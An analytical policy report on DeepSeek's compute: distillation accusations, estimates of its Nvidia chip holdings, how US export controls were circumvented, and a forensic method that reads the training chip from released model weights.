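GPU-hours also don't measure any help V3 got from other companies' models. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer pays for the queries and the training, but not for the stronger model's development, which its owner paid for. Training on a token takes the same GPU time whether a person or a model wrote it. AI companies routinely distil their own models, as DeepSeek did when it used an R1-series model to tune V3. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without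 permission.

Press reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had used OpenAI's outputs to train R1. Lambert noted that OpenAI's terms forbid competitors from doing this, but that violations are hard to prove because so much ChatGPT text is already on the web. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of large-scale distillation in early 2026.

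Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude models to DeepSeek. Anthropic said that the accounts had sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and that it had used data attached to the requests to identify specific DeepSeek researchers. Some prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. Others asked it to grade answers, which can supply the rewards for reinforcement learning, or to rewrite politically sensitive questions in a form that would pass censorship.

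Anthropic's account is fairly specific evidence that people at DeepSeek used Claude to produce training material, although Anthropic did not publish records that would let others check this. It is poor evidence about V3, because Anthropic gave no dates for DeepSeek's activity. The volume was also modest compared with the more than 13 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to MiniMax, nearly 90 times as many. If each of DeepSeek's exchanges had produced 10,000 tokens, a generous assumption, the total would be 1.5 billion tokens, or 0.01% of V3's pre-training text. The exchanges could matter more in later training, where developers use far less data. For R1, for instance, DeepSeek used 800,000 supervised examples.

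In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made a broader accusation against six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek. CyberScoop reported that the agencies described campaigns going back to 2024 and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The agencies also argued that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure excludes the cost of data acquired this way, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. If DeepSeek used such data for V3, they are right, but the figure already leaves out most of the programme's cost. China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and said distillation was common practice worldwide, including among American companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen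 and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

In the supplement to the 2025 Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek said that it had trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. It acknowledged that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek's researchers also told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

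Two outside researchers quoted by Scientific American found the rebuttal largely credible. Huan Sun of Ohio State University said it was as convincing as a publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, could not be completely sure, but said other labs' attempts to reproduce R1 suggested DeepSeek's method worked well enough without OpenAI's examples.

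However, DeepSeek's first statement covers only pre-training and its second covers only OpenAI's models, so neither rules out that DeepSeek used Claude's answers at a later stage. Accidental copying may also have helped. DeepSeek wrote that the worked reasoning in V3's pre-training text enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then reward, and some of that reasoning may have come from OpenAI's models.

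Anthropic, which supports export controls and competes with DeepSeek, argues that distillation makes the controls look less effective than they are, because observers mistake copied abilities for Chinese innovation. If copying contributed much to V3, that would be a good reason to give less weight to the model's low cost, but nobody has published evidence of how much it contributed. Anthropic also claims that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, but this argument is weaker for a case of this size. DeepSeek would have needed almost no chips of its own to collect 150,000 answers from Claude, because those answers come from the computers that serve Anthropic's customers.

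## Estimating how many chips DeepSeek had

Public counts of DeepSeek's chips in early 2025 range from about 2,000 to 60,000. The low counts come from DeepSeek and cover single jobs, such as training V3. The high counts come from outsiders who tried to include every chip DeepSeek could use. Most of these high counts repeat one estimate by SemiAnalysis.

### Chips that DeepSeek and High-Flyer have disclosed

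The oldest chips are the A100s in High-Flyer's 2021 cluster. An and colleagues put their number at 10,000. The Financial Times, cited by CSIS, reported that High-Flyer had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022 and had spent 1.2 billion yuan (about $180 million) on two data centres. Only four other companies in China, all large technology companies, had that many.

High-Flyer bought these chips legally and had no reason to hide them, so the count is fairly reliable. It is less clear how many of them DeepSeek could use, because High-Flyer bought them two years before Liang founded DeepSeek and also needed computing for its trading. CTV News reported that in September 2025 DeepSeek acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s, when it said it had used them to prepare for R1.

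DeepSeek has disclosed two counts of H800s. The first is the 2,048 that trained V3. The second comes from its account of the system that runs V3 and R1 for users, which DeepSeek's *open-infra-index*, a list of its published infrastructure software, includes under the title "DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview". Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the text. Over 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time, the service used 278 servers at its peak and 226.75 on average, each with eight H800s:

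- 278 × 8 = 2,224 H800s at the peak
- 226.75 × 8 = 1,814 H800s on average
- 1,814 × 24 hours × $2 = $87,072

The last figure matches the daily cost DeepSeek gave, so DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with each other. A second copy of the text, DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), has the same figures.

These could include the chips that trained V3. That run used 256 servers of the same kind, 22 fewer than 278, and ended before V3's release in December 2024, so the servers were available for other work by February. DeepSeek also moved servers between jobs, using some for research and training at night, when fewer people were asking questions. But this evidence is circumstantial, and if the two clusters were separate, DeepSeek had at least 4,272 H800s (2,048 + 2,224).

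The figure of 2,224 H800s is best treated as a minimum for DeepSeek's total. DeepSeek wrote that it ran the service on "all nodes" (servers) during the busy daytime hours. Read literally, that means all the servers it had, but it may have meant only those assigned to this service. If DeepSeek had only 2,224 H800s, serving users would have left an average of 410 of them free, or 9,840 GPU-hours a day. A training run the size of V3's would have taken more than nine months on that free capacity.

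### Tracing the larger claims

In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. Other outlets soon repeated the number, including Wccftech in Zafar's article *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs*.

On 31 January, SemiAnalysis published an estimate that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, and warned that this was not the same as 50,000 H100s. The German technology site heise online, in *DeepSeek*, suggested that Wang had confused the two, since the H100, H800 and H20 are all Hoppers. SemiAnalysis had been writing about DeepSeek for months, so Wang may have been repeating an earlier version of its estimate, in which case the two figures of 50,000 are a single piece of evidence.

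SemiAnalysis estimated that the 50,000 Hopper chips included about 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 H100s, which leaves 30,000 H20s. Adding High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s gives the 60,000 chips cited in later reports. CSIS notes that SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous industry sources. SemiAnalysis refers readers to a separate commercial product for the details, so most outsiders can't check the count. The National Security Data and Policy Institute called the reports of 50,000 Hopper purchases "unsubstantiated" in *Deepseek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025).

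The estimate gained authority in April 2025, when the House Select Committee on the CCP reported that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips. The committee gave the same four categories as SemiAnalysis and cited only SemiAnalysis for them. Its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), went further and said that DeepSeek "was reportedly developed using over 60,000 Nvidia chips". SemiAnalysis had estimated how many chips two companies could use for any purpose, not how many it took to build DeepSeek's AI.

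The House Select Committee on the CCP gave no new count of DeepSeek's chips in its January 2026 letter to the Commerce Secretary. It cited its own 2025 report for the claim that DeepSeek ran on restricted chips, and the Nvidia records it quoted don't include a total.

Two claims by US officials may rest on separate evidence. In June 2025, an official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s (Taipei Times, 2025). Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper (Reuters, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026).

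| Date | Claim | Source | Basis | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021–2022 | About 10,000 A100s | An and colleagues; Financial Times, cited by CSIS | Company paper and press report | High-Flyer's chips, later shared |
| December 2024 | 2,048 H800s | DeepSeek | Company paper | V3's final training run |
| January 2025 | 50,000 H100s | Alexandr Wang | Television interview | All of DeepSeek's chips |
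| January 2025 | 50,000 Hoppers, plus 10,000 A100s | SemiAnalysis | Anonymous industry sources | Chips shared with High-Flyer |
| February 2025 | 2,224 H800s | DeepSeek | Company account | Serving V3 and R1 at the peak |
| April 2025 | At least 60,000 chips | House Select Committee on China | SemiAnalysis | The same chips |
| June 2025 | "Large volumes" of H100s | US official, in the Taipei Times | Undisclosed | H100s only, with no number |
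| February 2026 | Blackwells | US official, in Reuters | Undisclosed | Training of a new model, with no number |

Only SemiAnalysis's estimate covers DeepSeek's whole fleet and divides it by type of chip. The official's statement in June 2025 supports its claim that DeepSeek had H100s, but does not establish that there were 10,000.

### Converting the chips to H100-equivalents

Adding up different kinds of chips is misleading because their speeds differ so much. The H20 has a peak 16-bit speed of about 148 trillion operations a second, compared with 989 trillion for the H100. It therefore counts as about 0.15 of an H100, while an H800 counts as a full one:

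- 10,000 H100s × 1 = 10,000
- 10,000 H800s × 1 = 10,000
- 30,000 H20s × 0.15 = 4,500
- total: 24,500 H100-equivalents

Even if SemiAnalysis counted correctly, the 50,000 Hoppers could do only about half as much arithmetic as the 50,000 H100s Wang described. The H20s make up 60% of the chips but provide 18% of the arithmetic.

Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* counts 147,645 A100s as 46,554 H100-equivalents, or about 0.315 each, so High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s add 3,150, bringing the total for all 60,000 chips to 27,650 H100-equivalents. According to *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Epoch AI normally compares chips by their peak speed on 8-bit operations, but for these chips the ratios are practically the same.

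This conversion suits training, where arithmetic is usually the main limit, better than serving users, where memory speed often matters more. The H20 has 96 GB of memory and can read it at 4 terabytes a second, both higher than the H100's figures, according to SemiAnalysis. Measured by memory speed, an H20 would count as more than one H100, and the same 50,000 Hoppers would be equivalent to more than 50,000 H100s.

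### Orders, deliveries and shared chips

The 30,000 H20s are also the part of the estimate most likely to include chips DeepSeek did not yet have. SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepSeek had access to the H800s and H100s and had "orders for many more H20's", without giving a number. The House committee listed 30,000 H20s as chips DeepSeek could already use and treated the orders as additional. Orders can be late or cancelled, so DeepSeek may have had up to 30,000 fewer chips than the committee listed.

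Nvidia was probably making enough H20s for DeepSeek to have 30,000. SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia had made more than a million in the previous nine months, and 30,000 is less than 3% of that. But DeepSeek's account of its serving system is a good reason to doubt that 30,000 were already running. Four weeks after SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepSeek was benefiting from H20s for serving models, DeepSeek stated that all its V3 and R1 services used H800s.

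DeepSeek could legally buy H20s at the time, so it had little reason to hide them. CSIS believes DeepSeek was also short of serving capacity that winter, so it is unlikely to have left thousands of suitable chips idle. The H20s could still have been awaiting installation, or running other models or High-Flyer's software. The most likely explanation is that DeepSeek had received few of them by late February. In that case, the estimate of 50,000 Hoppers would fall by more than half, but their combined computing power would fall by less than a fifth, because each H20 has only 0.15 of the computing power of an H100.

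SemiAnalysis said that DeepSeek and the hedge fund High-Flyer shared the chips and used them for trading as well as for research, training and serving users. The phrase "DeepSeek has 60,000 chips" leaves out this sharing. Nobody has published how the two companies divide time on the chips, so there is no good way to subtract High-Flyer's share.

Legal ownership is a poor test of which chips a company can use. According to Epoch AI, cloud companies own nearly all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek mostly ran its own data centres, but CSIS thought the company had bought or rented more capacity by the time it reopened sign-ups in early 2025. A fair count of DeepSeek's chips would therefore include any it rented and leave out those High-Flyer was using for trading.

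### The spending estimate

SemiAnalysis also estimated that the servers had cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost another $944 million. It calculated the first figure from its own chip count, as heise online's description makes clear, so the figure isn't separate evidence that the chips exist, although Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* said SemiAnalysis had "revealed" it. If some of the chips were still on order, the figure overstates the cost of what DeepSeek had installed.

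The average price is believable. CSIS gives the more exact figure of $1.63 billion, or about $27,000 per chip for 60,000 chips, including each chip's share of the server. The 20,000 H100s and H800s would cost $600 million at $30,000 each, not counting the rest of the server. That would leave about $26,000 for each remaining H20 or older A100, which looks high unless servers and networking made up much of the bill.

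The House committee reported that High-Flyer gave DeepSeek $420 million at the start, about a quarter of the estimated cost of the servers. The estimate could still be right, because High-Flyer paid for the A100s earlier and could have bought other chips itself. SemiAnalysis expressed more confidence in its lower figure of over $500 million.

The estimate also does not cover everything DeepSeek spent. CSIS says the $1.63 billion excludes the rest of the data centres, and heise online says the calculation leaves out the developers' salaries.

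### Claims about 2026 and later

The Blackwell allegation could change estimates of DeepSeek's chips more than any dispute about H20s. The official said the chips were probably in a cluster at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Deccan Herald's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. The official gave no number, so the claim can't be turned into an estimate. For illustration, 10,000 Blackwells of the type in the GB200 system would be equivalent to about 25,000 H100s, slightly more than all the Hoppers in SemiAnalysis's estimate.

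A larger number, from September 2026, is for chips DeepSeek planned to install. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek intended to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to serve users, and had no plans to train models on them. According to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek bets on 160,000 Huawei chips to power AI push*, the order could take more than a year to fill because Huawei might make only a few hundred thousand of the chips that year and had other customers.

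The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* adds that the site might begin operating partially in late 2027 or early 2028, and that DeepSeek had not confirmed the plan. Counting these 160,000 chips in DeepSeek's 2026 holdings would repeat the earlier confusion between orders and deliveries on a larger scale.

In October 2026, SemiAnalysis itself wrote that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs" and expected the company to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028 (Shan and Patel, 2026, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*).

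Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimated that Google DeepMind had roughly 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The Hoppers that SemiAnalysis estimated DeepSeek had in early 2025 would be 1% to 2.5% of that, although DeepSeek may have added chips later that year. Better figures for Chinese companies would probably require new reporting rules. ChinaTalk considered its estimate for the whole country in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* so uncertain that it called on the US government to monitor cloud providers.

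### A range for early 2025

The table starts with the best-documented chips and adds the less certain ones row by row. Each total includes the rows above it.

| Chips added | Total chips | Total H100-equivalents | Evidence for the added chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,224 H800s | 2,224 | 2,224 | DeepSeek's serving figures |
| 10,000 A100s | 12,224 | 5,374 | Company paper and press reports, but shared with High-Flyer |
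| 7,776 more H800s | 20,000 | 13,150 | SemiAnalysis |
| 10,000 H100s | 30,000 | 23,150 | SemiAnalysis; a US official gave no number and Nvidia denied it |
| 30,000 H20s | 60,000 | 27,650 | SemiAnalysis, possibly including orders |

A reasonable range for DeepSeek and High-Flyer together is therefore about 5,400 to 27,700 H100-equivalents. The lower end is fairly reliable because DeepSeek had an incentive to look efficient, so it is unlikely to have exaggerated the number of chips it needed. If it reported some H100s as H800s, the total would stay the same. However, if High-Flyer kept many of the A100s for trading, the lower end would be too high for DeepSeek alone.

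The documented chips could have handled most of DeepSeek's publicly known work. Based on the ratios at other companies, V3's whole development may have needed about 1,600 to 3,200 H800s for a year. Adding the 2,224 that served users at the peak gives about 3,800 to 5,400, close to the lower end of the range. But this leaves almost nothing for other models or for trading, so the true total was probably higher. According to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek promised access to tens of thousands of GPUs in its job adverts. This also suggests that it had more than 12,224 chips, although recruiters have reasons to exaggerate.

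The upper end is much weaker because it depends on every part of SemiAnalysis's count being right. The largest uncertain item is the 10,000 H100s, which make up 36% of the total. The upper end also isn't a strict maximum, since SemiAnalysis could have missed purchases or rented chips. Its estimate of 10,000 H800s is more plausible. CSIS puts Nvidia's earnings in China at more than $9 billion during the year when it could sell H800s there. At $30,000 each, 10,000 H800s would have cost $300 million, or about 3% of that, so the purchase was possible, though this doesn't show that it happened.

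The 2,048 chips that trained V3 would be 38% of the fleet's arithmetic capacity at the lower end of the range and 7% at the upper end.

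## Tracing how DeepSeek got its chips and where the rules fell short

DeepSeek could have obtained Nvidia chips by buying versions that the export rules allowed, smuggling restricted ones, or lawfully using chips in other countries. Each route points to a different fault in the controls. If a nearly unrestricted chip was legally on sale, BIS wrote the 2022 rule badly. Smuggling would mean the government failed to enforce its rules. Renting chips abroad would mean the rules had a gap, because until November 2026 they mostly controlled where chips went and not who used them over the internet.

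### How Nvidia adapted its chips to the 2022 rule

US officials knew in October 2022 that the rule would stop Nvidia from shipping the A100 and H100 to China. According to CSIS, which spoke to government sources, they expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, a much slower chip from 2017. They assumed Nvidia would need several years, the usual time for an AI chip, to design a new one that stayed under one of the rule's two thresholds.

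Nvidia modified its existing chips instead. Manufacturing leaves defects in many large chips, so Nvidia builds in spare components and small electrical fuses. Blowing a fuse turns off or slows one part of a chip, so a defect reduces performance without ruining the whole chip. Industry sources told CSIS that Nvidia blew fuses on A100s to slow their links to other chips, without changing their processing speed. Nvidia sold the result in China as the A800. The A100's NVLink alone reached the rule's link threshold, at 600 GB/s, so Nvidia only had to reduce that speed.

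The H800 also took some minor re-engineering, but Nvidia announced it in March 2023, about five months after the rule. If the officials had been right about the development time, even a fast project would have taken two years, and Nvidia would have had no such chip to sell until late 2024, when DeepSeek was finishing V3. The gap in the rule mattered so soon because the officials did not know how easily Nvidia could alter a finished chip.

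### The delay in closing the gap

Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022. BIS announced its correction ten months later, in October 2023, and the new thresholds took effect on 17 November. The H800 was on sale in China for about eight months, all after officials had recognised the problem.

Some delay was unavoidable, because keeping the H800 off the market completely would have required a new rule within about three months of December 2022, which is very fast for a regulation of this kind. But a rule that took six months would have cut the H800's time on sale from eight months to about three. BIS also used the 2023 rule to address the harder problem of large numbers of smaller chips. It could have dropped the link-speed test first, which would have been enough to cover the H800.

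Precise sales figures for the H800 aren't available. Nvidia sold more than $9 billion worth of products in China in the year to October 2023, including chips that few customers use for AI. If all of those sales had been H800s at $30,000 each, Nvidia would have sold about 300,000, so the true number must be well below that.

The legal chips also seem to have kept smuggling down. CSIS cites reporting by The Information, a technology news site, that there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling while the A800 and H800 were on sale, because they performed nearly as well as the A100 and H100. This makes DeepSeek's account of V3 more believable, since a company building a training cluster in mid-2023 could buy H800s openly and had little reason to take a legal risk for H100s that would have trained V3 only slightly faster. After November 2023, DeepSeek could no longer legally buy more H800s,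 which gave it a motive to buy restricted chips.

### The H100 allegations

The senior US State Department official who said in June 2025 that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s also said it had tried to evade the export controls by using shell companies in Southeast Asia to get restricted chips, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek aids China's military and evaded export controls, US official says*. A shell company exists mainly on paper, so an exporter checking one may see only a local business with no visible connection to China.

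The official declined to say whether DeepSeek had succeeded or to give details of the shell companies, so this part of the claim is only about an attempt. The claim about H100s has somewhat more support. Three sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s it had acquired after the US banned their sale to China, but far fewer than the 50,000 Alexandr Wang had claimed on television. Reuters could not verify a number. The sources' description would fit a few hundred chips as well as it fits SemiAnalysis's estimate of 10,000.

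Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used "lawfully acquired H800 products." This is useful evidence about direct sales, because Nvidia should know what it sold and to whom. It is much weaker evidence about chips that passed through several resellers, because a shell company is meant to hide the final buyer from the supplier. Nvidia also had a commercial interest in giving this answer, since evidence of diversion would strengthen the case for tighter controls on its products. DeepSeek did not respond to questions about its chips or the shell companies.

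DeepSeek's silence is weak evidence about whether it used illegal chips. CSIS points out that a Chinese company that admitted to training on H100s would be confessing to a breach of US law. A company with illegal chips would therefore hide them, but a company without them could also have many reasons to ignore a reporter's questions.

In February 2025, prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case that local media linked to the movement of Nvidia chips from Singapore to DeepSeek. The charges don't establish that the chips reached the company, but the case may eventually produce better evidence.

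None of this shows that DeepSeek trained V3 on H100s. CSIS says some Chinese media reported that DeepSeek used H100s for R1, but DeepSeek's later paper on R1 lists 512 H800s. DeepSeek had at least four times that many H800s, so it did not need other chips for a run of this size.

### The reports of smuggled Blackwells

The allegations about Blackwells concern V4, which DeepSeek released in April 2026, and have no bearing on how it trained V3. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* (2025) cited six people with knowledge of the matter, who said that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwells. They said that smugglers had the chips delivered to data centres in countries that could legally buy them, then took the servers apart and brought the pieces into China.

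Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) adds that the servers passed an inspection by equipment companies before anyone dismantled them. If so, a check at delivery would have found every chip where the paperwork said it was. Catching the scheme would have required a later inspection or chips that could report their location.

Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, which "seems far-fetched", according to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). ICT Business' *China Rejects Claims It Was Spying on Nvidia* gives a fuller version of the reply, in which Nvidia also promised to pursue any tip. DeepSeek did not respond.

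Trade statistics suggest that smuggling on this scale is quite possible. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), points out that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Taiwan records the country it ships to, while China records the country where the goods were made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figures.

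Many of these servers could be ordinary machines that need no licence. But Nanos and colleagues calculate an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 for the Indonesian and Malaysian shipments, which they consider too high unless many of the servers contained AI chips. They value this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. Some of it could be lawful, since Washington began to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 that year, although the conditions it set complicated shipments. These statistics also don't show who the final buyers were, so they make The Information's account more plausible without connecting any chip to DeepSeek.

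Nvidia became less dismissive of smuggling claims. According to Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had insisted for years that there was no evidence of AI chip smuggling. Huang testified to the US Senate in December 2026, and Euronews' *Are Nvidia's AI chips still reaching China?* (2026) described the testimony as an admission.

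In February 2026, a US official said that DeepSeek had trained on Blackwells, probably in Inner Mongolia, but would not tell Reuters how the government knew this or how the company had obtained the chips. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the claim rests on separate intelligence or on the same people who spoke to The Information. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond.

The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove the technical indicators that might reveal its use of American chips. If DeepSeek tried, it may have missed one.

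### How a model's weights can reveal the chip

The first technical evidence came from *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026 by Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue. The analysis uses only the model weights that the companies released.

The method relies on the starting values that software gives a model's weights just before training. These values look random, but the software calculates them from a single number, called the seed, so the same seed and settings always produce the same values. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) explains how the chip also affects the result. A GPU fills a large table using many parallel workers, called threads, with 2,048 for each streaming multiprocessor (SM). The H800 has 132 SMs, so it uses 132 × 2,048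 = 270,336 threads.

In simplified form, each thread has its own fixed sequence of numbers. On an H800, the threads put their first numbers into the first 270,336 places of the table, then start again and put their second numbers into the next 270,336. A B200, one of the Blackwell chips, has 148 SMs, so each of its rounds covers 303,104 places. The same seed therefore puts different numbers in place 300,000:

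- H800: the second number from thread 29,664
- B200: the first number from thread 300,000

Each expert weight matrix in V3 has 14.7 million entries, which an H800 fills with starting values in about 54 rounds. Nearly all of the starting values in a matrix that size depend on the GPU's number of streaming multiprocessors (SMs).

Training then changes most of these values, so nobody can read the number of SMs directly from a finished model. But some weights barely change, such as those for tokens that never appeared in the training text, and others keep a weak statistical relationship to their starting values. The researchers generated starting values for many combinations of seed and thread count and searched for the one that best matched these traces. They then tested that combination, without adjusting it, on weights they had left out of the search. For two models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash,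 they also confirmed the match on real Blackwell chips.

| Chips | SMs | Threads | DeepSeek model that matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H800, H100 SXM, H200 | 132 | 270,336 | V3 |
| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | 148 | 303,104 | V4-Flash |
| GB200, GB300 (Blackwell) | 152 | 311,296 | V4-Pro |

V3's result is consistent with either H100s or the H800s that DeepSeek reported. The results for V4 suggest that DeepSeek had access to at least two kinds of Blackwell system. Unemployment Labs also found Blackwell patterns in four models from the Chinese companies Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group.

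### How strong the matches are

A search that tries enough combinations will find some that fit by accident. Unemployment Labs tried about 6 trillion combinations and expected the best accidental match to reach about 8 sigma, where one sigma is the typical size of random variation. The strongest evidence for each of the six Blackwell models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and even the weakest individual test the group reported reached 20 sigma.

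Chance is therefore not a realistic explanation, but the sigma figures can't rule out a mistake in the method or another chip that leaves the same pattern. The group checked the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer each time. One check used Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra. Nvidia had said it used the GB200, a Blackwell chip, for one phase of the model's training, and the analysis correctly found 152 SMs.

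The latest models that the group could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper chips, so the method doesn't label every new Chinese model as Blackwell.

The only other chip the researchers found that could leave these patterns is AMD's MI300X, which also needs a licence for export to China. If it is set to use 148 or 152 of its processing units, it fills the tables in the same order as a Blackwell. The researchers told the two apart by small differences in how the chips carry out one calculation. Owen reports that V4-Flash had 377 usable values for which the two makers' chips give different results. Of these, 363 matched Nvidia's result and none matched AMD's.

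This test did not work for the other five models, including V4-Pro. Unemployment Labs still considers AMD very unlikely, because a company would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way. That seems right, especially for V4-Pro, since DeepSeek had evidently used Nvidia's chips for the smaller model released the same month.

### What the weights leave open

The pattern shows which chips created a model's starting values. A company could create them on one machine and train the model on others, so DeepSeek could in principle have produced the pattern with only brief access to a few Blackwells. More likely, DeepSeek also trained V4 on them, because training software usually creates the starting values on the chips that will do the training. Unemployment Labs says its findings support this conclusion but don't prove it.

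If Blackwells did train both models, the group estimated that DeepSeek needed 2,000 to 2,500 of them for two to three months to train V4-Pro, and 1,000 to 1,500 for six to eight weeks to train V4-Flash. The group used the 6 FLOP rule of thumb and assumed that the chips reached 35% of their peak speed. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek reported.

These estimates fit the "several thousand" Blackwells in The Information's account only loosely, because the number for V4-Pro could be anywhere from 750 to 6,000 under other reasonable assumptions. At the group's price of about $70,000 per chip, the cluster in its best estimate for V4-Pro would be worth $140 million to $175 million.

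It is also impossible to tell from the weights where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access to them, or whether anyone broke US law. The starting values would be the same whether the Blackwells were in Inner Mongolia or in a rented data centre in Malaysia. Moonshot AI's K3 has the same pattern as V4-Pro, and China Money Network reported that White House adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.

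The evidence that DeepSeek used Blackwells for V4 is now strong, because published data that others can test agree with two earlier reports. The evidence that the chips were in China is weaker because it still depends on anonymous sources, though both The Information's sources and the US official said they were there.

The method may also become less useful now that companies know about it. A developer could avoid the Blackwell pattern by creating a model's starting values on an older chip and copying them to the training cluster. That would take little extra work, so a Hopper pattern in a future model would be weak evidence that its developer had no Blackwells.

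### Using chips abroad

Chinese companies could use chips without smuggling them. A company in Shenzhen can rent servers in Malaysia, send its data and software there over the internet, and download the finished model. Under the rules as Reuters described them in June 2025, this was legal unless the Chinese company was on a US trade blacklist or the exporter knew that the chips would help develop weapons of mass destruction. The US had not blacklisted DeepSeek.

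One of the State Department official's accusations against DeepSeek therefore described conduct that was probably lawful. Besides the shell companies, the official said DeepSeek was "seeking to access" data centres in Southeast Asia to use American chips remotely. This indicates interest in renting, but doesn't establish that DeepSeek ever trained a model that way.

Renting and smuggling can also involve the same supplier. According to Grunewald, Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company with close ties to China, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. US authorities also suspect it of smuggling chips into China. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing.

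Chinese companies may also have been able to buy restricted chips for their own use abroad. In June, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that officials were worried about purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Stanciuc traces the gap to May 2025, when the Trump administration abandoned a worldwide licensing system from the final days of the Biden administration. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that abandoning the system left unclear which parts of the earlier guidance still applied.

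The officials feared that such purchases were legal, but BIS later wrote that the rules already required a licence for shipments to any company with a parent in China. If BIS is right, the problem was enforcement, since exporters should have checked who owned their customers. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier data centre projects "contestable", so the courts may have to decide. Nobody has publicly accused DeepSeek of using this gap.

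BIS restricted remote use of advanced chips in an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence to ship these chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows the centre will supply a "significant volume" of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres also need a licence if they start supplying such customers after receiving the chips, and those that already do so have 90 days to get one. BIS will decide applications case by case, and it exempts recommendation systems used by shops and social media companies. To reduce smuggling, the rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States.

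The requirement applies when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, gives these customers access to chips with a combined processing score of more than 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster. This is the same score that BIS uses for individual chips, so the limit can be compared with DeepSeek's known training runs:

- one H100 or H800: about 15,800
- chips needed to reach the limit: 12 million ÷ 15,800 = about 760
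- V3's cluster: 2,048 × 15,800 = 32.4 million
- R1's cluster: 512 × 15,800 = 8.1 million

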